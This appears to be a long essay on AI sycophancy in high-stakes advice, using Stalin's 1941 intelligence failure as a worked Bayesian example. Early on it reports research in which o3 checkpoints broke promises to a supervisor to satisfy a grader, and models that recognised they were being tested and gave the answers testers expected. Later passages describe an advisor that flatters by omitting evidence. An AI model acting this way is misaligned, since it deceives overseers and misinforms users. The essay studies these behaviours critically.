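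In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) measured how far a model aims for a high score rather than good work. The two aims produce identical behavior as long as the grader rewards good work, so the researchers changed what the model believed the grader rewarded. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's texts, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other's, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. The model counted as a "reward-seeker" to the extent that the two copies then behaved differently, each following its own grader.

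Researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
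|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could be the more honest of the two or the less honest, depending on what it had read about its grader. The same trend appeared in some of the other tests, including ones about trivial coding style, where the late versions followed the grader against the wishes of users or developers. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that the method correctly identified which of the three each model favoured.

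These were unfinished versions of o3, not the released product, and the strength of the effect varied between tests. But the experiment exposes a problem that simpler tests of sycophancy would miss. A leader whose approval decides an advisor's score is acting as its grader. An advisor like the late version of o3 would be candid as long as it expected him to reward candour, and could look honest until he stopped rewarding it.

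### Remedies in training and written rules

Developers could penalise agreement during training, but this would also penalise the AI for agreeing when the user is right, which is often. If a leader is right about 70 per cent of the questions he raises, an advisor that always agrees with him is right 70 per cent of the time, and one that always disagrees is right 30 per cent of the time. Neither tells him anything, because he could have predicted every answer. To reward candour, the developer has to know which of the user's opinions are wrong.

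Developers can train a model on questions whose answers they already know and hope that what it learns carries over to forecasts, which they cannot check in time. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may only teach the model which situations get checked. In some of their trials, models recognised that they were being tested and chose the answer they expected the testers to approve of.

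OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 even though its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. On 29 October 2026 it published a revised Spec, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new Spec is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

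OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation and describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of. Together, the two values come close to describing a candid advisor, and an advisor that follows them can't use loyalty as an excuse for telling a leader what he wants to hear.

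The model still has to work out what the user wants, and a new part of the Spec explains how it should use conversations and stored memories to do so. This is sensible, since people rarely spell out everything they want. But the model can also learn from the same material which answers would please them, and OpenAI noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in a hard case. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully live up to the new Spec, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. The company is looking for training methods that would make the principles part of how the models behave.

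### From ordinary users to heads of state

The participants in these experiments were mostly American adults who thought about quarrels with relatives or solved a number puzzle for about a dollar. None of the experiments involved a head of state, and Chandra and colleagues' study had no human participants.

The findings about the AI systems themselves probably apply best to a leader's advisor. A model trained on approval learns to give answers that win approval from any user, including a powerful one. Leaders also tend to speak with conviction, and statements made with conviction drew the most agreement in the British tests. However, the models were somewhat less sycophantic about medical and mental health topics than about hobbies, perhaps because developers had been more careful where mistakes do more harm. Developers might take similar care with military advice.

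It is harder to say how a leader would respond to the flattery. He has staff and rival sources of information, and he has met flatterers before. In the simulations, a user who understood the flattery did much better than one who did not. But that user distrusted the chatbot's agreement, whereas Stalin distrusted the people who disagreed with him. Cheng and colleagues found that people who saw their advisor as objective were more easily swayed by its flattery, so a leader who distrusted his officials and thought a machine was impartial might be worse off with one than without.

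Chandra and colleagues suggest that their model might help explain why very powerful people can seem detached from reality, since subordinates have always flattered their superiors. They have not tested this. The people in the experiments each had one short conversation, while a leader might consult his AI advisor every day for months. If his reactions were used to train it, it would agree with him more after each conversation.

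## The 1941 reports put before a pleasing AI advisor and a candid one

In the experiments, AI systems leaned towards what their users already thought. Stalin thought Germany would make demands before it attacked. A calculation with invented numbers, which are not estimates of the real chances in 1941, shows how an advisor that leaned towards his view could have changed his decision without telling him anything false.

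### Three pieces of evidence

Suppose Stalin initially sees a 10 per cent chance that Germany will attack that summer without warning, a 60 per cent chance that it will issue an ultimatum first, and a 30 per cent chance that it will make no move until Britain falls. By 20 June his advisor has three pieces of evidence: the German build-up, Churchill's warning, and the departure of German ships and embassy families while Germany still made no demands. The table gives the chance of seeing each one under each German plan.

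| Evidence | Attack this summer | Ultimatum first | No move until Britain falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up on the border | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Churchill's warning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| June departures, no demand | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

As in the earlier example, the build-up is equally likely whether Germany plans an attack or an ultimatum, and Churchill's warning is almost equally likely under all three plans. Only the departures favour an attack over an ultimatum, because they are four times as likely if Germany plans to attack.

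Multiplying the starting chances by these figures gives 0.10 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0648 for an attack, 0.0864 for an ultimatum and 0.0012 for no move. The next table shows the results as percentages after each piece of evidence.

| Evidence reported so far | Attack | Ultimatum | No move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Build-up | 14% | 82% | 5% |
| Build-up and Churchill | 15% | 80% | 4% |
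| All three | 43% | 57% | 1% |

A candid advisor reports all three pieces of evidence and tells Stalin that the chance of an attack is about 43 per cent. A pleasing advisor truthfully reports the build-up and Churchill's warning but leaves out the departures. Stalin's estimate of the chance of an attack then rises to only 15 per cent, and he becomes much surer of an ultimatum.

The pleasing advisor would look quite frank, because it has brought Stalin two alarming facts, one of them from Churchill, and has made him slightly more worried. It behaves like the truthful flatterer simulated by Chandra and colleagues. They compare the problem to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can use strategy to win more convictions even though the judge knows the strategy.

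### When an alert is worth ordering

An alert has a cost if Germany was not going to attack, because it might start the war that Stalin wanted to avoid. Let *p* be the chance of an attack, *L* the loss an alert would prevent if the attack came, *q* the chance that an alert would provoke a war that was not otherwise coming, and *W* the cost of that war. The alert is worth ordering when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *W*.

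If *L* is 30 and *W* is 100, in whatever units Stalin used to weigh armies and territory, and *q* is 0.1, the two sides are equal when *p* is 25 per cent. He should order the alert if he thinks an attack is more likely than that, so he should order it at the candid advisor's estimate of 43 per cent but not at the pleasing advisor's 15 per cent. On the full evidence, an alert would prevent an expected loss of 12.8 and risk one of 5.7, so leaving out the departures increases his expected loss by about 7 units.

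The threshold is far below 50 per cent, so an alert can be right even when an attack is not the most likely outcome. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) shows this with a much larger model of the days before Pearl Harbor. In it, a US Navy analyst thinks there is a 9.5 per cent chance that Japan's carriers will strike Oahu, where the American fleet lay, and an 85.5 per cent chance that they will strike Manila Bay. An alert at Oahu is still justified in the model on 2 December, five days before the attack.

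It does so because Blum and Paté-Cornell treated a surprise at Oahu as 100,000 times as bad as an alert. They admit that they based these values only on their own sense of history. The model also has no term for an alert that starts a war, because American commanders already regarded war with Japan as inevitable. Stalin's fear of provocation raises his threshold to 25 per cent.

An alert also prevents less the later it comes, and the reports of departures reached Stalin only in the last few days. If an alert could by then prevent a loss of only 10 instead of 30, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent, and a candid estimate of 43 per cent would no longer justify an alert. Copple (2024) argues in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that military planners should act on ambiguous warning, because the search for certainty can be disastrous. In 1973, Israel counted on 48 hours' notice of an Egyptian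 attack and began a partial call-up of reserves only on the morning the war started.

A candid advisor could have reduced this problem by telling Stalin in May what evidence would change its estimate. If he had known then that German ships leaving without their cargo would raise the estimate above his threshold, he could have had the orders ready.

### If Stalin expects an alert to start the war

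Suppose Stalin thinks an alert is as likely as not to provoke a war, so that *q* is 0.5. The threshold then rises to 62.5 per cent. Even though he believes the candid advisor's best estimate, he is still right to do nothing, given what he believes about the alert.

To change his decision, the advisor would have to challenge that other belief as well. With an attack at 43 per cent and the other values unchanged, an alert is worth ordering only if the chance of provoking a war is below about 22 per cent. There were decent arguments that it was:

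- Stalin believed Hitler would not willingly fight on two fronts. If so, a Soviet alert was unlikely to make him start a second one. Stalin could still fear that German generals would stage an incident, but that was a narrower danger.
- The precedent of 1914 concerned general mobilisation. Moving troops into their positions at night and dispersing aircraft would have been much less visible and much less threatening.
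- The war might have come in 1942 anyway. An alert that provoked it would then have cost Stalin a year of preparation, which was serious but less than the whole cost of a war.

Together, these arguments could lower the threshold a lot. If Stalin came to accept that the chance of provoking a war was 0.3 and that his loss from an early war would be 50, the threshold would be 33 per cent, and the candid estimate would exceed it.

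A pleasing advisor could therefore give Stalin an honest forecast and still tell him what he wanted to hear. It would report a 43 per cent chance of attack and then agree that an alert would probably bring on the war. Anyone who tested it only on its forecasts would think it candid. It would also be hard to catch later, because if Germany attacked without an alert, nobody could learn whether an alert would have provoked war too.

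### Bad files and loaded questions

So far the candid advisor has had good reports and has read them correctly. An AI advisor in 1941 would have worked from reports that Soviet officials had already selected and interpreted, including some from German agents. The table shows what a candid advisor with the same starting beliefs would conclude if its reports or its method were worse.

| What changes | Chance of attack | Alert at a 25% threshold? |
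|---|---|---|
| Nothing: full file, read correctly | 43% | Yes |
| Officials hold back the departures, and the advisor assumes there were none | 4% | No |
| The advisor counts two officials' reassurances as independent evidence | 16% | No |
| The advisor trusts the planted agent Berlings | 9% | No |
| The advisor thinks Berlings may be a plant | 30% | Yes |
| The advisor discards Churchill's warning | 40% | Yes |
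| The advisor discards Churchill's warning and the departures | 14% | No |
| The advisor counts 14 false dates as separate evidence against an attack | 16% | No |
| The advisor counts them as one piece of evidence | 40% | Yes |

Withholding reports can do more harm to a candid advisor than to a pleasing one. An advisor that has read hundreds of reports and found no sign of Germans leaving may reasonably take this as evidence that they are staying. If it doesn't know that somebody has removed reports, its estimate falls to 4 per cent, below the 15 per cent that the pleasing advisor's selection produced.

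Golikov could not have caused this alone, since news of the departures came through Merkulov and Mikoyan. Even if his inflated count of German divisions in the west had made the build-up useless as evidence, Churchill's warning and the departures would still have put the chance of an attack at 40 per cent.

Golikov's conclusions were more dangerous than his figures. An advisor might treat his view that Germany would deal with Britain first, and a similar one from Maisky in London, as two independent expert opinions. If it thought each was twice as likely to appear when no attack was coming, its estimate of the chance of an attack would fall from 43 to 16 per cent. If it recognised that a frightened official would have written the same thing in either case, it would disregard both opinions and the estimate would stay at 43. An AI advisor would therefore have needed the original reports from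 all five services, and some idea of what each official stood to lose by sending bad news.

The double agent Berlings had reported that the troops were there to put pressure on Stalin. Suppose an honest agent would report this 80 per cent of the time if Germany planned an ultimatum and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. An advisor that accepted the Berlin station's rating of Berlings as reliable would put the chance of an attack at 9 per cent. Another advisor might think it equally likely that he was honest or a German plant who would tell this story 90 per cent of the time whatever Germany planned. It would put the chance of an attack at 30 per cent and raise the chance that he was a plant from 50 to 64 per cent.

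Whenever a source sends a new report, Blum and Paté-Cornell's model revises that source's credibility and reweighs all of the source's earlier reports. An advisor built this way would have trusted Berlings less with each week that passed without a German demand.

Stalin might also have asked a loaded question, such as "Which of these warnings are British provocations?" A candid advisor could have agreed to set Churchill's warning aside. Discarding it entirely lowers the estimate only from 43 to 40 per cent, so Churchill's motives made little difference. The question would have done harm if it had led the advisor to explain away the departures too, perhaps as staged for Soviet observers.

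Some evidence suggests that the wording of a question can shift an AI system's view of a real crisis. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave five models the news available just before the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026. Judging by the published scores, the models gave an average chance of 81 per cent that the United States would strike Iran directly. When asked whether Washington could put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action, they gave an average of 52 per cent. It is hard to hold both estimates at once, although the two outcomes are not strict opposites. One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, gave 75 per cent for the strike and 65 per cent for sanctions or diplomacy.

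The false invasion dates can mislead an advisor that tracks how often its sources have been right. If it treats each of the fourteen dates that had passed by 21 June as only 10 per cent more likely if no attack is coming than if one is, and counts them separately, its estimate of the chance of an attack drops to 16 per cent. But the dates were not independent. Several probably reflected the same German plan as it slipped, or the same rumours in Berlin. If the advisor counts them as a single piece of evidence of the same strength, its estimate is 40 per cent.

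### When a candid advisor would also have been wrong

With only the build-up and Churchill's warning as evidence, even a candid advisor would have put the chance of a German attack at 15 per cent. In April or May it would have told Stalin that an ultimatum was much more likely than an attack and that an alert was not worth the risk. The British Joint Intelligence Committee also doubted at the time that Germany would attack.

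Even on 20 June, the candid advisor puts the probability of an ultimatum at 57 per cent and of an attack at 43 per cent. If Stalin had asked it what Hitler would do next and it had answered in one sentence, it would have told him to expect demands. That answer would have been honest, but it would have confirmed his mistake. The advisor could have done better only by giving him the probabilities and relating them to the decision he faced.

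It would also have failed if it had started by giving an attack less than about a 5 per cent chance, because all three pieces of evidence together would not then have raised its estimate past the 25 per cent threshold. A system that learned about Germany from Soviet experts could easily have started that low. According to Copple, Israeli intelligence in 1973 worked from a set of assumptions known as "the Concept", under which Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles. A computer that started from the Concept could have missed the attack even if it made no errors in its arithmetic.

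The result in the example depends mostly on the judgement that, if Germany were planning an ultimatum, there would be only a 20 per cent chance of it pulling out its ships and families before making a demand. Someone who thought a serious bluff would look like this might say 50 per cent, which would reduce the chance of an attack to 23 per cent, just under the threshold. The abandoned cargo at Riga favours the 20 per cent estimate, but two honest analysts could disagree about it.

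Germany could also have deceived a candid advisor by making a false demand. Suppose Berlin had sent Moscow a list of terms on 18 June, while the ships were leaving. If the advisor thought such a demand five times as likely under a real ultimatum as under a planned attack, its estimate would have fallen to about 4 per cent. Egypt did something similar in 1973. It had held exercises near the Suez Canal every year so that Israel would see the troops there as routine, and shortly before the attack it announced that it was sending 20,000 reservists home. German deception in 1941 was elaborate, but it did not include a demand, which would have best supported the ultimatum story.

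### Why asking a present-day model proves little

A modern AI system has been trained on thousands of accounts of Barbarossa, so it would very likely predict an attack if given the 1941 reports and asked what Germany will do, even if told to forget everything after 20 June. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write in *History LLMs* that such models "cannot forget" and that no prompt can fully remove their hindsight.

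In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can ignore what they know about later events. They used nine models and 477 forecasting questions, and told the models to use only what anyone could have known before January 2023. If the models could do this, they would have done equally well on questions whose answers they had probably seen in training and on questions whose answers came too late for that. The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap in performance between the two groups, and only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers such events so heavily.

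About 98 per cent of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet the forecasts were too good. Models with extra training in reasoning mentioned later events least but had larger gaps. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes breaking a forecast's explanation into claims and keeping only those that someone could have known at the time. This should catch explicit mistakes, such as a mention of the Battle of Stalingrad, but it may miss later knowledge that shifts the forecast without appearing in the explanation.

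June 1941 is an especially bad case for testing an AI's foresight. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that hindsight inflates a model's score most on events that surprised people at the time and that later writers covered heavily. In their model, a forecast moved only halfway from the estimate made without hindsight to the true outcome gets 75 per cent of the benefit of knowing the answer, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. If a system would have put the chance of invasion at 43 per cent without hindsight, that halfway shift would raise its forecast to 71 per cent and make it look far better at forecasting than it was.

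Asking a model about 1941 today is also a poor test of whether it flatters the user. The user knows that Germany attacked and usually thinks Stalin was blind to the warnings. A pleasing model would agree, so its criticism of Stalin would look like candour.

### A fairer test

One remedy is to disguise the file by changing the countries, names, dates and weapons, while keeping the order in which the reports arrived, which source sent each one and how reliable that source had been. Along with the accurate reports, the file would need to contain the false and reassuring ones, including those that later editors left out. After each run, the tester would ask the model which historical event the file resembled and discard the run if the model named Barbarossa. This check would not catch a model that partly recognised the story, so the disguise would have to be thorough.

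The test would also need files from crises that ended without a war. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that people who write questions about the past already know what happened, and that their choice of questions can give the answer away. A model might infer that an invasion followed just because someone had assembled a thick file of warnings about one. If some of the crises ended in a deal, a model that always predicted war would score badly.

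To measure how far a model changes its advice to please the leader, the tester would give it the same file twice. In one version the leader asks an open question, and in the other he first says that the warnings are British provocations and that Germany will present demands. The tester would compare the probabilities the model gave, the reports it mentioned, and its view of whether an alert would provoke a war. This comparison is useful even if the model has some hindsight, because it has the same hindsight both times. The hindsight might make the model harder to influence, though, so the test could underestimate how far an advisor without it would shift toward the leader's view.

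Researchers could run the same comparison on two versions of a model, one whose trainers rewarded accuracy and another whose trainers scored every answer as Stalin would have in May 1941. This would most closely match the difference between a candid advisor and a pleasing one.

The other remedy is to use a model trained only on text from before the invasion. Göttlich and colleagues have trained a family of models, called Ranke-4B, on text from before fixed dates. According to a summary by iamwil, in *History-LLMs Project*, the dates are 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The 1939 version would suit a test on Barbarossa, provided the file covered the war so far, including the fall of France. Giving the same file to the 1946 version would show roughly how much hindsight helped. This is close to Zhang and Stadie's method of comparing a model with a similar one that could not have been trained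 on the answer.

These models are still weak, however. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained one on text up to 1913 and tested it and several others on historical events from before their cutoffs. The best, talkie, which has a 1930 cutoff, correctly described and dated about 35 per cent of the events. The 1913 model managed 6 per cent. A model that limited might miss the importance of the Riga ships because it could not follow a long file, and its mistake would reveal little about candour.

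Later knowledge also gets into these models. The 1930 model could name the American president of 1936. Luo and colleagues' model knew about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, because libraries had catalogued later volumes of some journals under the year the journal first appeared. One such volume with an article on the eastern front could spoil a test on 1941.

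### The closest tests so far

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on the 1941 reports. The survey *Large Language Models in Politics and Democracy* (2024) mentions a project that used language models to simulate both world wars, but those models' training data presumably included how the wars had gone. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) gave models intelligence reports about a terrorist plot. The models described each document but missed the connections between them, and did not suggest that a suspicious ship might be carrying dangerous cargo. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the study is more useful for designing such a test than for predicting how a current model would do.

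*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports a test closer to forecasting. It measured how surprising the model found short descriptions of events, and surprise rose for events after 1930. That shows the 1930 cutoff mostly works, but not whether the model could weigh conflicting reports. When asked about the chance of a second world war, talkie answered that one was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026*. This is a single answer, and many well-informed people in 1930 would have agreed with it.

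Li, Li and Zhou's study of the Iran war comes closest, because the war began after the models' training had ended. They chose 11 moments in the crisis and gave each model only the news published before each one, starting with 158 articles on the eve of the strikes. When asked directly about American strikes, every model rated them likely. But when asked how the dispute would be resolved, the models predicted a quick settlement and described the American build-up mainly as a way to force concessions. GPT-5.4 wrote that the continuing talks suggested "coercive diplomacy rather than a final decision for immediate war". There was no reason for the models to flatter anyone in Tehran, but their answers to the second question were very close to Stalin's view.

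Even this test may have let in some later news. One model, answering a question dated 28 February, discussed the appointment of a new Iranian supreme leader, which the study's timeline puts on 3 March. This could be because news sites often update articles after publishing them. The parallel with 1941 is also loose, since the United States had been threatening Iran openly, whereas Germany was hiding its plans. Li, Li and Zhou did not tell the models what any leader believed or wanted to hear. They therefore measured how well the models could forecast a war, but not whether the models would have warned an Iranian leader who was sure there would be no war.

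## Who would have heeded a candid advisor

An accurate forecast of the invasion would have helped only if someone acted on it. In June 1941 that decision was mainly Stalin's, and scholars disagree about whether any advisor could have changed his mind.

### Whether anyone could have moved Stalin

The intelligence scholar Uri Bar-Joseph and the political scientist Rose McDermott attributed Stalin's mistake to his personality, citing extreme paranoia, trust in Hitler and a high "need for cognitive closure", meaning a craving for certainty and a dislike of ambiguity. The historian Geoffrey Roberts rejected this diagnosis in *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism* (2018). After decades of work in Stalin's personal archive, he thinks Stalin's suspicions were political and ideological. Borrowing another biographer's phrase, he writes that Stalin's thinking had a "political rationale", which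 his lieutenants and many ordinary Soviet citizens shared.

Roberts argues that Stalin thought Hitler was as rational as he was, and so unlikely to risk a two-front war. The reports contradicted one another, the predicted attacks did not come, and the British really were spreading rumours about Hess. Stalin disliked contrary intelligence, but he did not stop it from reaching him or order his officials to make it match his opinions. He also approved many measures to prepare the western districts for war.

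Roberts now puts more weight on how much damage Stalin thought a mistake would do. Soviet planners expected their frontier defences to hold a German attack while the Red Army prepared massive counter-offensives. Roberts thinks Stalin discounted the warnings more than he disbelieved them, because he thought getting the date wrong would not be disastrous. His generals were just as confident, and did not foresee how heavy the first blow would be or that their own counter-offensives would expose the forward armies to encirclement.

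Bar-Joseph replied three days later. The generals also wanted to delay the war, he wrote, but from May onwards they expected an attack and asked for measures to meet it, nearly all of which Stalin refused. He argued that fear of British deception could not explain the nearly four million soldiers along the border or the German aircraft photographing Soviet territory. The others who misjudged the danger, he wrote, had not seen all the information, thought Stalin was a genius, and were afraid of him.

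Bar-Joseph is right that a British plot could not explain the German army's buildup. But Stalin also expected a German ultimatum, which could explain it, and Bar-Joseph's reply does not address this. Bar-Joseph also writes that Stalin categorically rejected all his spies' warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the divisions Stalin moved west. Roberts makes too much of the fact that Stalin never told his officials what to conclude, because Stalin made his wishes clear enough when he demanded to know who had written a warning so that he could punish them.

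The two accounts call for different advice. If Roberts is right, a candid advisor should have spent less time on the chance of an attack and more on what a surprise attack would do to the Red Army. The alert threshold of 25 per cent in the earlier example was based on an alert preventing a loss of 30. If Stalin thought it would prevent a loss of only 5, the threshold would be 67 per cent, and an estimate of 43 per cent would not have persuaded him to order an alert. If Bar-Joseph is right that Stalin could not bear ambiguity, telling him "43 per cent" would have been a poor choice, because he would probably have heard it as "no".

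Bar-Joseph and McDermott describe Stalin during the battle for Moscow in the autumn of 1941 as a leader who learned, and Roberts agrees. So Stalin could take in unwelcome intelligence a few months after the invasion, which makes a fixed defect of personality a less likely explanation for his dismissal of the earlier warnings. But by then he had lost armies by being wrong, and no advisor could have given him that experience in advance.

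Stalin had also partly given way on the evening of 21 June, when Timoshenko and Zhukov stood by a deserter's story and handed him a draft order. It seems people could persuade him, but only late, and more easily if they brought him something concrete to sign.

### Why a threatened ruler prefers loyalty

Stalin also decided who advised him. Two economists, Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, show how a perfectly rational dictator can end up choosing poor advisors. Their model, which first circulated in 2023, works as follows:

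1. The ruler appoints a lieutenant and decides how competent he should be.
2. The regime is either safe or vulnerable. The lieutenant sees a signal of which it is, and the more competent he is, the more often the signal is right.
3. The lieutenant reports the signal to the ruler, truthfully or not.
4. The ruler then either pays for a precaution or does without. She loses power if the regime is vulnerable and she has taken no precaution.

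The lieutenant may have a reason to lie, because the opposition might reward him if the ruler falls. Only he knows how large the reward would be. If he hides a danger and the ruler survives anyway, she punishes him. Having seen a sign of danger, he betrays her when

*R* > *w* + (*w* + *π*) × (1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) / (*qθ*).

Here *R* is the opposition's reward, *w* the lieutenant's wage for loyalty, *π* the punishment, *q* the chance that the regime is vulnerable, and *θ* the chance that his signal is right. For a very competent lieutenant *θ* is close to 1, so the last term almost vanishes. He is nearly certain that the ruler will fall if he keeps quiet, so he has little fear of punishment and a modest reward is enough to bribe him.

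The table uses invented numbers to compare two lieutenants. The regime is vulnerable 30 per cent of the time, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 9. Rewards average 2, and large ones are rarer than small ones.

| | Signal right 80% of the time | Signal right 92% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| How sure he is of the danger after a bad signal | 63% | 83% |
| Smallest reward that buys him | 6.8 | 3.0 |
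| Chance that he hides a bad signal | 3% | 22% |
| Chance that the ruler loses power | 6.8% | 8.5% |
| Chance that the ruler pays for a precaution | 37% | 26% |

The more competent man spares the ruler needless precautions, but he is also more likely to betray her. She does better with him if losing power is four times as bad for her as taking a precaution, but better with the less competent man if it is eight times as bad.

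A ruler who kills her rivals faces fewer challengers, but anyone who overthrows her has more reason to kill her in turn. So she appoints less competent people, who also serve her badly on matters that have nothing to do with plots against her. Egorov and Sonin blame disasters such as Nicholas II's entry into the First World War on inner circles that failed to warn the ruler, rather than on treason.

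Much of this fits Stalin. He had killed rivals and officers on a huge scale, and he replaced the outspoken Proskurov with a man who had never worked in intelligence. But the ruler in the model always follows her lieutenant's advice, whereas Stalin overruled Fitin to his face. The model also leaves out the fear that probably drove Golikov, because its ruler punishes only lies. Its less competent lieutenants are badly informed, not flatterers. However, *How Autocracies Unravel*, an article in Kellogg Insight, from Egorov's university, describes ageing autocrats as left with the guidance of sycophants. A ruler who also punished honest bad news would be worse off than the model's ruler.

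### An advisor that its owner can retrain

An AI advisor might seem to free the ruler from this choice, because the opposition cannot offer it office or property. If no reward can tempt it, in the model it never betrays her, however competent it is, so she can safely use the best system available.

However, people have to build and run the system, and the opposition can tempt them. The more skilled they are, the better they can hide any changes they make to it. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) summarises an argument by Elise Annett and James Giordano that military AI systems determine "which data are viable and valuable" before a commander sees any options. Whoever sets those priorities has some of the commander's power. Egorov and Sonin similarly argue that a ruler who relies on information human subordinates have gathered privately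 is in effect sharing power with them.

The ruler in the model chooses a lieutenant before hearing his report, but the owner of an AI system can hear its answer, dislike it and have the system retrained. He may corrupt the system without intending to. HKU Business School's *AI Sycophancy* points out that people who rate answers naturally prefer agreeable ones, even when they know those answers may not be objective.

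Retraining could also remove candour more thoroughly than a purge. Even after Stalin's police had killed many of his best intelligence officers, Fitin told him that the Berlin agent was reliable. If Stalin had retrained an AI advisor and installed the new version everywhere, no candid copy would have remained in use. But while he could not consult Proskurov again after having him shot, he could have kept the old version of the AI and asked both versions the same question to see how far the new one had moved towards his opinions.

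An owner can also change suppliers. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks. According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), the department said using several suppliers would help it avoid depending on one. The department can compare the systems' answers, which should make a flattering system easier to spot, but it can also drop a company whose system keeps giving unwelcome answers. Although the software has no career to protect, the company that makes it could lose contracts and may train it to avoid such answers.

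### Whether Stalin would have believed a machine

After Stalin dismissed the Berlin report as disinformation, Fitin began to doubt the agent he had just vouched for. A candid AI advisor would have kept its estimate the same unless the evidence changed. With no family to protect and no wish for Stalin's job, it could have given him that unwelcome estimate every morning. In the experiments on flattery, many participants called the AI system objective or fair, so Stalin might have been less suspicious of it than of a general.

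But Stalin suspected anyone who might be behind a messenger as well as the messenger, and an AI system has makers and sources. He would surely have taken a British system's warning for a provocation. A Soviet system's designers would have had teachers, foreign colleagues and pasts for the police to investigate. Moscow distrusted Sorge partly because Stalin's police had shot the men who hired and directed him. If they had also shot the designers of Stalin's AI advisor, Moscow would have regarded it as the work of enemies.

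The system would also have drawn on files that Stalin thought were full of disinformation, so he could have dismissed its estimate even if he trusted the system itself.

A present-day government can also come into conflict with the maker of an AI system. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes the debate over lethal autonomous weapons as central to the Trump administration's fight with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. That dispute was not about the accuracy of Claude's assessments, but officials who regard a company as an opponent may readily attribute an estimate they dislike to the company's politics.

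Suppose Stalin starts with a 10 per cent estimate of the chance of an attack, and an honest machine would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if an attack was coming and 20 per cent of the time if not. If he trusts the machine, its alarm raises his estimate to 31 per cent. If he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone has rigged it to raise the alarm whether or not an attack is coming, his estimate rises to only 14 per cent.

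The machine could have avoided some of this distrust by citing the reports that had changed its estimate. Stalin could have had someone telephone the port of Riga to confirm that German ships were leaving half loaded, without having to trust the machine. He could still have found a harmless explanation for the departures, but he could not have accused the machine's designers of inventing them.

### Autocrats and bad data

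*Spirals of Delusion* (Henry Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) was an early statement of the worry that AI would feed a ruler's illusions. The essay appeared in *Foreign Affairs* three months before ChatGPT's release and was about machine learning in general. It was a response to the historian Yuval Harari, who had argued that AI could turn the concentration of information from a dictatorship's weakness into its main strength.

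They replied that officials falsify data when their careers depend on it, and that a system trained on false data will repeat the falsehoods. Democracies have this problem too, but they have more critics who openly point out the mistakes. They wrote that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies", a line quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*.

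The essay offered little evidence for this. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) admitted that the essay's boldly stated arguments were "plausibility claims". He pointed to a test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student. Yang took ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese company used to judge how politically sensitive a post was. Because people censor themselves on Weibo, a system trained on their posts was bad at recognising what they might say in a crisis.

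Giving the system many more Weibo posts hardly helped, but adding posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, outside the censors' reach, made it much more accurate. Farrell concludes that authoritarian governments depend on freer societies for some of their accurate information. Yang was studying censorship, so his result is only an analogy for military intelligence, but it suggests that Stalin's AI advisor would have gained more from a few sources who had no reason to fear Stalin than from another thousand reports by his own officials. The list of German units that Cadogan read to Maisky came from such a source, but it was the government Stalin suspected most.

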